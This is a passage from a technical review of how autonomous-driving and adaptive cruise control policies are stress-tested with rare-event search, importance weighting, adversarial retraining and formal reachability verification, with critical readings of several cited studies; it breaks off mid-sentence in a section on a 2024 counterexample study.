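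Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scenarios tested so far. For any untested scenario, the model predicts the lowest TTC and how uncertain that prediction is. The search simulates the scenario with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its TTC would fall below the lowest found so far, counting any result that isn't lower as zero. If the lowest so far is 1.2 s, a scenario with a predicted TTC of 1.3 s and a standard deviation of 0.1 s has an expected improvement of 0.008 s. A scenario with a predicted TTC of 2.0 s and a standard deviation of 1 s has an expected improvement of 0.12 s, so the search tries it first even though its predicted TTC is higher. This is a good way to find failures with few simulations, but the share of chosen scenarios that fail is not an estimate of the failure probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure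 Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) develops a Bayesian method that also estimates this probability.

The cross-entropy method gradually shifts a probability distribution towards dangerous scenarios:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Select the most dangerous, for example the 1% with the lowest TTC.
3. Adjust the distribution, such as its average gap and speeds, to make those scenarios more likely. Scenarios that are common in ordinary traffic count for more in this step.
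4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then draw a final sample and use it to estimate the failure probability.

Adaptive multilevel splitting does not need a formula for the distribution of failures. It splits one rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Draw scenarios from the original distribution and rank them by their lowest TTC.
2. Discard a fixed share of the safest, for example half. The TTC at the cut becomes the first level.
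3. Replace the discarded scenarios with copies of the rest, and change the copies slightly at random. Accept only changes that keep a scenario below the level, and accept them at rates that preserve the proportions of the original distribution.
4. Repeat with lower and lower levels until one reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the shares that remained in each round.

If each round keeps half the scenarios, 13 rounds reach a probability of about 1 in 8,000. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that also steers. They defined failure as a TTC below 0.1 s and found about one failure per 10,000 ten-second simulations, or one per 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with the same number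 of random simulations. Random sampling was better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so the real system may avoid some of these failures.

Adaptive stress testing searches over events during a drive, such as sensor errors or another car's movements at each step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second learning agent to choose these disturbances. The agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. It also receives a fixed bonus if the drive ends in failure, or a penalty proportional to how far the drive was from failing if it doesn't.

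Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the agent learns to look for the most likely path to a failure. Suppose one crash requires a single 1-in-1,000 disturbance and another requires three 1-in-20 disturbances. Their logarithms add up to −6.9 and −9.0, so the first scores higher. Without this term, the search could settle for implausible failures, because another driver can almost always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment. The search finds a likely failure but doesn't estimate how often failures occur overall.

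| Method | Result | Does it estimate a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | outcomes at evenly spaced scenarios | roughly, with weighting |
| Bayesian optimisation | dangerous scenarios | no, in its usual form |
| Cross-entropy method | a distribution rich in failures | yes, with weighting |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | failures in their original proportions | yes |
| Adaptive stress testing | a likely path to failure | no |

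### Importance weighting

To turn searched scenarios into a failure probability, researchers have to correct for having chosen dangerous ones on purpose. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the search distribution. Let F(x) be 1 if the controller fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

p = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × F(x)

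The second sum is an average over scenarios drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as its importance weight, P(x)/Q(x), instead of 1. To estimate p, a researcher adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of runs. Q(x) must be above zero for every failure scenario that can occur under P, or the sum leaves out the failures where Q(x) is zero.

For example, suppose the lead vehicle makes an emergency stop in 0.1% of ordinary episodes, and a search raises that share to 80%:

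| | Emergency stop | No emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of original distribution | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of search distribution | 80% | 20% |
| Runs | 800 | 200 |
| Crashes | 500 | 0 |
| Weight of each crash | 0.00125 | about 5 |

Half of the 1,000 searched scenarios end in a crash, but the estimated collision rate is 500 × 0.00125 / 1,000, or about 0.06% (one crash in 1,600 episodes). If the controller never crashes without an emergency stop, the standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Random sampling would need 1.6 million episodes for the same precision.

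That condition matters because one crash among the 200 other runs would add 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, making it nine times as high. The small standard error could be badly misleading, since 200 runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 1.5%.

The 50% crash share also depends on how often the search picks emergency stops, so a count of failures found by search is not a collision rate. Two such counts are comparable only if they come from the same search.

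A well-chosen search distribution can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Zhao and colleagues modelled the lead vehicle on 163,332 recorded car-following events, then shifted its acceleration at each step towards the most probable path to a crash. Their weighted estimate reached the target precision in 3,840 runs instead of 430 million. In many of the crashes, the lead vehicle sped up, the following car accelerated to catch up, and the lead vehicle then braked hard. When the researchers drew accelerations from a wide uniform distribution instead, a million runs did not produce a usable estimate. The more efficient method also relied on a linear model of the following car and its hand-written controller, and no such model is available for a neural network controller.

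For a neural network, learning a good distribution for the search also takes simulations. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method on two learned driving policies in highway traffic. For the first policy, 100,000 weighted runs gave a failure probability of 20 in a million with a standard error of 9 in a million, compared with 14 in a million for 100,000 random runs. But learning the distribution had taken another 500,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for random sampling would have given a standard error of about 4.5 in a million, so the search was not worthwhile. For the second policy, which used a camera, learning the distribution took only 20,000 runs, and the search was worthwhile even with those included.

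### The April 2026 ACC study

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, applied importance weighting to a simple ACC braking problem. They started with a set of states that should be safe if the following car can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². From 100 million random samples, they estimated that a state in this set leads to a collision within 10 seconds with probability 0.00845. The standard error is about 0.1% of the estimate, so the estimate serves well as the true value.

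Their method first trains a statistical classifier on simulated examples to locate the failures, marking out a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set. It then draws a share α of its samples from this region and the rest from the original distribution. This mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α), so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate as it could in the example above.

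Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the failure probability:

limit = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. This limit is compared with the ordinary binomial limit, which uses the number of failures in a random sample.

Taking ten times as many samples brought the importance-sampling limit about ten times closer to the true value, but the binomial limit only about three times closer. When distance from the true value was plotted against the number of samples on logarithmic axes, the slope was about −1.0 for the importance-sampling limit and about −0.5, with more variation, for the binomial limit.

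The faster rate cannot last indefinitely. It comes from the last term of the formula, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the middle term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Because the mixture always includes ordinary samples, V never reaches zero, so with enough samples the middle term dominates and the slope returns to −0.5. A limit with a steeper slope is not necessarily tighter at every sample size.

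This was a fairly easy test for a method aimed at rare events, since the failure probability was almost 1%. The car was a moving point with a simple braking rule, not a learned policy. A neural network could fail in several scattered regions that are harder to learn. If the car always braked as hard as it could, every one of these crashes belongs to the unavoidable-collision set at 3 m/s², and the result reflects an optimistic assumption about the brakes rather than a controller's mistakes. In the same paper's test on a simulated quadrotor drone, the learned region missed some failures, and importance sampling had only a small advantage over the binomial method. After a million samples, the limit was 0.0138 with importance sampling and 0.0143 with the binomial method, against a true value of about 0.0137.

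### The July 2026 study of a commercial planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in the software of a self-driving truck when another vehicle cuts in front of it on a highway. The search adds an error to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceives it, and can change the error at every step. The assumed errors grow with distance. At 50 m, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 m.

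The researchers compared random errors with two kinds of search. One was adaptive stress testing. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those. After training, they tested each method again:

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 |
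| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 9, or about 3% |

All three rows describe the same planner in the same scenario. Only the first directly estimates a collision rate under the assumed errors, and by the rule of three that rate is probably below 0.15%. Warner and colleagues did not weight the other two results to obtain a probability, but the searches did find failures that random testing missed. The Intelligent Driver Model, the usual hand-written benchmark, crashed in 40.1% of random tests, so a search that works on it may be much less effective on a commercial system.

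The 300 diffusion runs also included ten near-misses, in which TTC fell below 1.5 s without a collision. Warner and colleagues class four of the nine collisions as unavoidable, because the required deceleration exceeded the truck's limit of 7 m/s², and the other five as planner failures. This probably undercounts planner failures. Required deceleration rises as the gap closes, and it crossed the limit only 0.23 s before impact on average. By then the truck could not stop in time, but earlier braking might have prevented the crash. Replaying each case with full braking from the start would show whether the collision was avoidable.

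To look for common causes, the researchers reduced 300 error sequences from stress testing to their main patterns and grouped the sequences into three failure modes. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways ones. The sideways errors followed nearly the same pattern every time, which suggests that the search had settled on one kind of failure. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer crashes, but they were more varied and involved errors that were more likely to occur.

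The failures carried over to slightly different scenarios. Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 m closer or farther away and ran the stress-testing agent without retraining it. The truck crashed in all 100 runs of each version. They also rebuilt typical error sequences from the three groups, and these caused crashes in every scenario tried. The weakness therefore extends beyond one exact starting position, but a shift of 5 m is small, and every test was still a cut-in.

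The paper describes its error model as an upper bound, but the bound applies to the size of the errors and not necessarily to their timing. The model draws a new error at each step, whereas a real sensor can be wrong in the same direction for seconds. A small, persistent error could be more dangerous than a large one that changes constantly, so a sensor that meets the specification could still perform worse than the modeled one.

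### Missed failures and misleading ones

Once a search has found one type of crash, it may keep returning to it. In the ACC tests by Dagdanov and colleagues, the cross-entropy method converged on a single region of failures, while Bayesian optimisation and multilevel splitting found several. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the same tendency in methods that look for individual failures.

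When estimating a failure probability, missing a failure region is worse than wasting simulations. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with only two variables and three failure regions. An existing method missed the third region, which biased its estimate of the failure probability. Missed regions are harder to avoid when there are more variables, and the engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) called large numbers of scenario variables a key limitation of such methods.

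A search can find many failures and still miss whole types of them. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on Baidu's Apollo driving software. Its own method found 310 collisions on average, covering 11 types, while an older method found 302, covering only 5.

A search for the lowest TTC will also favour starts in the unavoidable-collision set, and crashes from these starts reveal little about the controller. Researchers should remove these starts before searching, particularly if they plan to train on the failures.

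Other failures are avoidable but extremely unlikely. Importance weighting gives them little influence on the estimated rate, provided the original distribution is realistic. If that distribution makes emergency stops ten times too rare, the estimated rate of crashes during emergency stops will be ten times too low, however many simulations the researcher runs.

### Searching again after an update

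Search results apply only to the policy that was tested. Suppose retraining eliminates the earlier example controller's crashes in emergency stops but makes it crash in 1% of ordinary episodes. The true collision rate rises from 0.06% to 1%. If the researcher reuses the old search distribution, only 200 of 1,000 runs are ordinary episodes, and there is a 13% chance that none of them ends in a crash, which would make the estimated rate zero.

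Norden and colleagues argue that tests should adapt whenever a driving policy changes, because a fixed set of scenarios encourages overfitting and false confidence. After each update, researchers need to search again, starting from a broad distribution of scenarios and not only from the old failures. They should also test a random sample of scenarios, because random sampling can detect common new failures with few tests.

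Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make one fail while the other stays safe. They used it to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with its predecessor. Applied to an ACC policy before and after retraining, the same method could find regressions, meaning likely scenarios in which only the new version fails. Measuring how common these regressions are would still require running both versions on a random or properly weighted sample of scenarios.

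## Experiments that retrain on discovered failures

Dagdanov and colleagues search for failures to train on. They train each policy in rounds called generations. Generation 0 lasts 300,000 steps, about eight hours of simulated driving, with starting states drawn uniformly from the full ranges of speed and gap. The researchers then search for scenarios in which the policy has a low time-to-collision (TTC). Each search simulates 8,192 scenarios and adds them to a library. Generation 1 continues from the same weights for another 300,000 steps, with some episodes starting from uniform draws and others from the library. After Generation 3, the policy has trained for 1.2 million steps, with the same reward throughout.

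The researchers repeated this procedure with five ways of filling the library: grid search, random sampling, Bayesian optimisation, the cross-entropy method and adaptive multilevel splitting. The resulting policies were trained on different scenarios, but with the same network, reward and number of training steps.

### The library weights

By Generation 3 the library holds scenarios from three searches, one for each earlier generation. Newer scenarios get more weight because they target the mistakes of a more recent policy. The weights are in the ratio 1:2:3. Dagdanov and colleagues do not give the split between uniform starts and library starts, but if it is even, the shares in Generation 3 are:

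| Source of the starting state | Share of episodes | Episodes out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 1/2 | 600 |
| Search of Generation 0 | 1/12 | 100 |
| Search of Generation 1 | 1/6 | 200 |
| Search of Generation 2 | 1/4 | 300 |

(The published formula, taken literally, gives the three searches weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/2. These add up to more than 1 and favour the oldest search, which contradicts the accompanying text, so 1:2:3 is the sensible reading. One passage also describes later generations as drawing only from the library. That would double the three library shares and remove the uniform starts that help the policy keep its old abilities.)

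A generation of 300,000 steps contains 1,200 full-length episodes, or somewhat more if crashes cut some short. With an even split, Generation 3 therefore trains on only about 300 of the 8,192 scenarios from the latest search, or under 4%. Removing the uniform starts would raise this to only about 600. The search takes up to 2 million simulation steps, nearly seven times as many as the training that follows. A smaller search, or longer training on its results, might have been a better use of the simulator.

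The term "failure library" is also imprecise, because Dagdanov and colleagues describe adding every searched scenario, including those the policy handled safely. Random sampling probably fills the library with mostly harmless scenarios, while a good directed search adds many dangerous ones.

### Collisions after retraining

In the first of two tests, the researchers ran every generation of the policies on uniformly drawn starting states, with seven random seeds, and found fewer collisions after each round of retraining. This is encouraging because uniform starts include many situations that the search did not select. Since total collisions fell, retraining must have fixed more scenarios than it broke.

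The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the published graph divides each result by the collisions in Generation 0 and gives no absolute rates. A drop by half could mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. About 5.6% of uniform starts lead to unavoidable crashes at a braking limit of 4 m/s², so a policy that began at 8% would have much less room to improve than one that began at 30%.

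For the second test, the researchers ran the Generation 3 policies on 1,000 risky scenarios with a TTC below 5 s:

| Method that filled the library | Collisions in 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Grid search | 328 ± 21 |
| Random sampling | 182 ± 15 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 ± 17 |
| Cross-entropy method | 105 ± 25 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 ± 12 |
| No learning (Intelligent Driver Model) | 0 |

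The policy trained with multilevel splitting crashed about a seventh as often as the one trained with random sampling. Grid search did worst, possibly because it tests the same points in every generation, so later searches add no new scenarios to the library.

The ± figures are standard deviations over five random seeds. Dagdanov and colleagues do not specify what the seeds changed. If they changed only random events within episodes, and the episodes were independent, the best policy's standard deviation would be about 5 instead of 12. The seeds therefore probably changed something larger, such as the training run. If each seed was a separate training run, multilevel splitting's lead is much larger than chance would explain, but the gap between the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation is borderline.

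The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000, did not crash in any of the 1,000 scenarios. Every collision was therefore avoidable, at least for a car that can brake at 4 m/s², so the learned policies' collisions were mistakes. The best learned policy still crashed in 27 scenarios after three rounds of retraining. The IDM also had a lower average TTC than the learned policies, so a comparison based on TTC alone would have ranked the only collision-free controller as the most dangerous.

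It is a little surprising that the test contained no unavoidable crashes, since a search for low TTC tends to favour starts from which no controller could avoid a collision. The researchers may have excluded such starts, or the lead vehicle may have accelerated away in time.

### The source of the risky scenarios

Dagdanov and colleagues built the second test by running the cross-entropy method, Bayesian optimisation and multilevel splitting on the finished policies and picking 1,000 of the resulting low-TTC scenarios at random. The scenarios were new to all five policies, but three of the policies had trained on libraries filled by the same search methods, and those three scored best.

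Each search method tends to find certain kinds of failure repeatedly, as the cross-entropy method did with its single region. A policy trained in that region has an advantage when about a third of the test comes from it. The two policies with the worst scores had no such advantage, because their libraries came from grid search and random sampling, which supplied none of the test. A fairer comparison would take its scenarios from a search method that filled none of the libraries, or draw avoidable scenarios at random.

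The test also has no score for Generation 0, so we can't tell whether 27 collisions is an improvement, or by how much. If the Generation 0 policy would have crashed in 500 of the 1,000 scenarios, retraining helped with every library, but if it would have crashed in 150, retraining made the policies trained with grid search and random sampling worse. Running Generation 0 on the same scenarios would still favour it somewhat, because the researchers chose them for being dangerous to the retrained policies.

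There is also no table of which scenarios each round fixed and which it broke, so the remaining 27 collisions could be old failures that retraining did not fix or new ones that it caused. Engineers could try to remove old failures with more training, but new ones would be a reason to keep the previous version of the policy.

### Equal training without the discovered failures

Generation 3 has trained on discovered failures, but it has also trained four times as long as Generation 0. The extra training time alone could explain much of the fall in collisions, because eight hours of driving is not much for a policy that starts with random weights. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues' constrained controller needed about 68 hours to meet its safety limit.

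The missing control is a policy trained for the same 1.2 million steps on uniform starts only. If it crashed as rarely as the others, the library would have added nothing. A stricter control would also get ordinary training for as many steps as the three searches used, up to 6 million more. An engineer with a fixed amount of simulator time needs this second comparison to decide whether searching is worthwhile.

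The policy trained with random sampling is close to the first control. If its library kept every sample, as the description suggests, it trained almost entirely on random scenarios. It crashed in 182 of the risky scenarios, compared with 27 for the policy trained with multilevel splitting, which suggests that the choice of scenarios matters. But the test used for this comparison favours the directed searches.

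Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment with a proper control. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ACC policy and a simpler braking assistant in three ways, with the same learning algorithm, network and settings. The control method used lead vehicles from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. The second used an adversary, a separate neural network that controlled the lead vehicle and was trained to lower the policy's reward. The third used the cross-entropy method to search for starting states and lead-vehicle movements that made the current policy crash or drive backwards. After 200,000 steps of ordinary training, this search ran once every ten updates, and the policy trained on the ten failures it returned.

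They repeated each method with ten random seeds and tested the policies on 28,037 recorded drives that they had kept out of training, as well as on as many drives with random lead-vehicle acceleration. These are the average collision rates:

| Training | ACC, recorded traffic | ACC, random traffic | Braking assistant, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.24% | 0.33% | 4.59% |
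| Adversarial network | 0.17% | 0.26% | 2.70% |
| Search for failures | 0 | 0 | 0.015% |

For ACC, a collision rate of 0.24% is about 67 collisions per policy, and training on discovered failures removed all of them. The test scenarios did not come from the search, so similarity between training and test cannot explain the result. Retraining also caused no new collisions in these drives, although it may have reduced comfort or efficiency. All ten training runs produced collision-free policies, but with only ten runs, up to about a quarter of future runs could still produce a policy that crashes on the same test.

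Wang and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the adversarial network's weaker result. The search targets crashes directly, whereas the network targets situations with low reward, which a policy can get by driving too slowly or following too closely without being about to crash.

Their test was easy in some respects. Both cars could brake at 10 m/s², more than twice what some ACC systems deliver. The starting gap was always long enough for the ego vehicle to stop if the leader braked fully, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 s. The recordings had a median length of only 13.6 s, so the researchers extended the drives to 20 s by appending each acceleration signal in reverse. It is unclear whether the advantage would hold with weaker brakes and longer drives, but this is the best evidence so far that discovered failures are more useful for training than the same amount of ordinary traffic.

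### Adversarial lead vehicles

Other researchers train the source of failures alongside the policy. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) started with a car-following policy trained by imitation learning to copy the recorded actions of a simulator's built-in driver, which keeps a headway of 2 s. They then trained it further while a second network, the adversary, drove the lead vehicle and earned more reward as the headway shrank. To keep collisions avoidable, they limited the lead vehicle to speeds between 12 and 30 m/s and braking of at most 6 m/s².

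The retraining experiments take their setup from an earlier test method, described in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020). In a typical attack, the lead vehicle repeatedly speeds up and slows down until the follower accelerates hard to catch up, and then the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

To protect normal driving, Kuutti and colleagues added a penalty for choosing actions that differ from those of the original policy. They then tested each retrained policy in normal traffic and against five new adversaries. Each new adversary had 2,500 episodes to learn how to cause crashes:

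| Policy | Collisions in normal driving | Average headway in normal driving | Collisions per new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.0 s | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty for changed actions | 0 | 21 s | 0 |
| One fixed adversary, with the penalty | 55 | 3.3 s | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary, with the penalty | 0 | 2.0 s | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries, with the penalty | 0 | 2.0 s | 456 |
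| 25 learning adversaries, with the penalty | 0 | 2.0 s | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries, with the penalty | 0 | 2.0 s | 320 |

The original policy had no collisions in normal driving, so retraining introduced all 55 in the third row, even though the researchers penalised changes to the original actions. The policy had learned to handle one unchanging opponent, and new adversaries made it crash in almost every episode.

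The policy in the second row failed in a different way. It never crashed, but it followed at an average distance of 585 m, which is useless for cruise control. Ranking the policies by collision count alone would have put it first.

The improvement seems to come from the variety of adversaries. With 25 adversaries that kept learning, collisions fell by 90% from the original level and normal driving hardly changed. With 50, collisions rose again. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that each adversary had too little practice, because the total number of training episodes stayed at 2,500. The difference could also be chance, since the five repetitions appear to vary the test adversaries rather than the policy's training.

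These counts measure how easily an opponent can learn to make the policy crash, not how often it would crash on a road, because the new adversaries learned during the test. This makes it a demanding test of unfamiliar situations. It also avoids the main weakness of the risky scenarios in the Dagdanov study, because each adversary starts from scratch.

A related experiment outside car-following gave a more mixed result. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021), retraining against a car that tried to cause off-road errors reduced the collision rate of both tested policies but increased the time to the first collision for only one.

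### Learning from recorded crashes

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, used discovered failures as a fixed dataset instead. Adversaries caused more than 11,000 crashes with the same original policy, and the researchers kept the last second before each one. They trained a new network on these recordings and two hours of good driving. The network learns one range of actions that a good driver would take and another that leads to crashes. In the recorded crash states, training pushes the good range away from the bad one.

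Against new adversaries, collisions fell from 800 to 0. A control that used the same type of network as the full method, but trained only on good driving, had 63 collisions, so more than 90% of the improvement came from changing the network. The crash data can explain only the removal of the last 63, and a version that used that data without pushing the two ranges apart still had 51. In ten hours of normal driving, the control crashed once, that version crashed twice, and the full method had no crashes.

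In normal driving, the new policy's shortest headway was 1.13 s, against 1.74 s for the original, and its smallest gap was 11 m, against 24 m. A collision count would not show this loss of safety margin, and the average headway barely changed. The loss may be because, in the study's examples, the original policy keeps accelerating towards a 2 s headway even when the lead vehicle is already braking, while the new one gives more weight to matching speeds. The new policy reacts better to sudden braking but allows shorter gaps, and it sometimes brakes and accelerates unnecessarily.

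### Correcting the unsafe actions

The last second before a crash is often too late to prevent it. At 6 m/s², a car can shed only 6 m/s in that time, so the important mistake may have come earlier. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, look for that earlier mistake and correct it before retraining. Their safety requirement for ACC is that the car never exceeds 30 m/s and always keeps a gap of at least 10 m plus its braking distance. Their method works as follows:

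1. Run the controller in 10,000 random scenarios and find the runs that break the requirement.
2. Find when each violation starts and ends.
3. Search for a replacement for part of the control signal, beginning no later than the violation, that makes the run safe with little change. A genetic algorithm tries different start times, end times and accelerations.
4. Run the scenario again with the correction and repeat if the car breaks the requirement elsewhere.
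5. Add the corrected run to the training data and retrain the network to copy its actions.

This gives the network a specific correct action in each state, whereas reinforcement learning has to discover one by trial and error. The search usually finds several acceptable corrections, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing among them. One picks the correction that only just satisfies the requirement, another the one closest to the original actions, and the last picks at random. They tested two ACC controllers on 1,000 new runs:

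| Version | Safe runs, small network | Safe runs, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Retrained on barely safe corrections | 76.0% | 96.7% |
| Retrained on the closest corrections | 97.9% | 81.9% |
| Retrained on random corrections | 97.1% | 72.3% |

In four of the six cases, the retrained controller was less safe than the original. The choice that worked best for the larger network, reducing unsafe runs from 159 to 33, was the worst for the small one, where unsafe runs rose from 26 to 240. Retraining the small network must have broken at least 214 runs that were safe before. Retraining the larger one must have fixed at least 126 unsafe runs, though it could also have broken up to 33 that were safe before.

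The controllers did about equally badly on the 10,000 runs used for retraining, where the small network's safety rate fell from 96.8% to 75.6%. The network had not learned to drive safely even in the scenarios with corrected examples, so the problem was not just a failure to generalise to new ones. Lyu and colleagues suggest that poor retraining is partly to blame and recommend adjusting its settings or trying another way of choosing corrections. That is reasonable advice, but engineers would need a separate set of scenarios for comparing these options. If they used the final test, they could pick a version that did well on it by chance.

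The experiment also has no control that retrains the network without corrected runs, so the second round of training might have changed the results by itself. Lyu and colleagues report a single result for each combination, so readers can't tell how much another training run would differ. Their safety rate covers speed and distance violations as well as collisions, so a car that briefly drives at 31 m/s counts as unsafe even if the road ahead is empty.

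Each correction took about six and a half minutes of computing for the small network and nine for the larger one. Correcting all 1,800 unsafe runs of the larger network took about 280 hours of computing. A method that is this slow and may make the controller worse is only useful if the controller is tested thoroughly afterwards. One option is to test it on sampled runs. Kresse and colleagues instead use formal proof to judge retrained ACC controllers.

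### Retraining on safety-check failures

A car with a safety filter collects training data as it drives, because each intervention marks an action that the filter classified as unsafe. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) tested this approach on a simulated three-lane highway with up to 30 other cars. The policy chooses once a second among 12 combinations of speed and lane changes, so the task is broader than ACC.

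Whenever the policy proposes an unsafe action, the check replaces it and stores the original action in a separate memory, with the same penalty as a collision. The policy can then learn to avoid that action without causing a crash. Li and colleagues, by contrast, did not penalise unsafe proposals when they trained with the action governor.

After initial training, the researchers let one copy of the policy keep learning for 30,000 episodes at a lower learning rate and left another copy unchanged. The number of interventions stayed roughly constant for the unchanged copy and fell steadily for the other, though never to zero. Nageshrao and colleagues offer two possible reasons why interventions continued. A neural network only approximates the value of each action, so it can still choose an unsafe one. The rules of the check are also rigid, so the check may intervene when there is little danger.

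The second reason seems quite plausible. The check requires a gap of more than 15 m plus the distance closed in three seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it intervenes at 30 m, where braking at about 0.4 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. Many interventions are therefore not near-misses, and a policy could reduce them just by driving more cautiously. The average speed after the extra training would help rule this out, but the study doesn't report it.

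The comparison with an unchanged policy shows that easier traffic did not cause the reduction. But it cannot separate the effect of the stored interventions from the effect of more training, because the unchanged policy had neither. The extra training also took place in the same simulator. New kinds of traffic, or data from real cars, would be a better test of adaptation.

### Work since 2025

No one appears to have published a replication of the Dagdanov experiment since 2025, and newer studies of adversarial training deal with other driving tasks. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fairly similar method. It trains a driving policy, trains adversaries against it, and then trains another driving policy in traffic made up of those adversaries. But it measures the improvement against the same adversaries, so the improvement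 may not carry over to new ones. In *ARC*, a policy trained against one fixed adversary crashed almost every time it met a new one.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training its adversary, but the task is a left turn across oncoming traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) covers general driving, including yielding at intersections. Chen and colleagues (2025) did study speed control in a three-vehicle simulation, but they designed the dangerous scenarios by hand instead of searching for the policy's own failures.

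A replication would not need much computation. Three searches and four generations of training come to about 200 hours of simulated driving per policy, and the simulator is simple and free to download. A control without the library could be trained in the same number of simulated hours, and testing both on the same scenarios would take only a few hours more.

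## Formal verification before and after repair

The retraining experiments measured each new policy's collisions in a sample of drives, which can miss rare failures. Engineers can use formal verification to try to prove that no drive from a chosen set of starting states ends in a collision. The proof covers every state in the set, but only for a mathematical model of the cars and traffic. Engineers can repeat the verification after retraining, and it would fail if the new policy could cause a collision from any of those states.

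### Reachability analysis

The usual method, reachability analysis, follows whole sets of states instead of single drives:

1. Choose a starting set, such as all gaps from 40 to 41 m combined with all closing speeds from 9 to 10 m/s.
2. Work out the range of actions that the policy can choose within that set.
3. Use the vehicle model to calculate every state the cars could reach one step later.
4. Check whether a collision is possible at the end of the step or during it.
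5. Repeat from the new set.

Suppose the policy brakes at 2 to 3 m/s² in this set, each step lasts 0.1 s, and the lead vehicle holds its speed. After one step, the gap is between 39.0 and 40.1 m and the closing speed is between 8.7 and 9.8 m/s. Both ranges are about 10% wider than before. Some of that growth may be an artefact of the calculation, which combines the smallest gap and the highest closing speed with the gentlest braking, even if the policy brakes hardest in that state.

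*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable for a neural network. Verification tools therefore calculate a larger set that is certain to contain all of them. If this larger set contains no collision, the policy is safe in the model. If it does contain one, the policy may crash, or the approximation may be too loose. Kresse and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no method can settle every case.

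A common remedy for a loose approximation is to split the set and check each part separately, since smaller sets give tighter results. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) apply this to a standard set of benchmarks in *Closing the Loop*. One is an ACC task with six state variables in which the lead vehicle brakes abruptly. Their tool verified 50 steps of it in half a second, while four other tools took 10 to 111 seconds and a fifth reached no conclusion. Their tool also verified five of the seven other benchmarks whose requirements hold. It failed on a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and on a spacecraft-docking task with only four, so the number of variables is not the only difficulty.

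That ACC proof covers only 50 steps, but some proofs cover drives of any length. If the set of states reachable at one step lies within the set for the previous step, no new states can appear later. A proof that rules out collisions up to that step therefore rules them out for the whole drive.

### The 2024 counterexample study

Teuber and colleagues reached the same kind of unlimited guarantee in 2024 without following sets of states through time. They started from a rule they had proved safe for a simple ACC model, in which the lead vehicle holds its speed and the ego vehicle can brake at up to 100 m/s². The rule specifies which accelerations are safe in each state. For example, the car may coast for one step only if full braking could still prevent a crash afterward. A car closing at 30 m/s needs a gap of at least 4.5 m to brake in time. If it starts 6 m behind its leader, coasting for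 a tenth of a second leaves only 3 m, so the rule forbids coasting.

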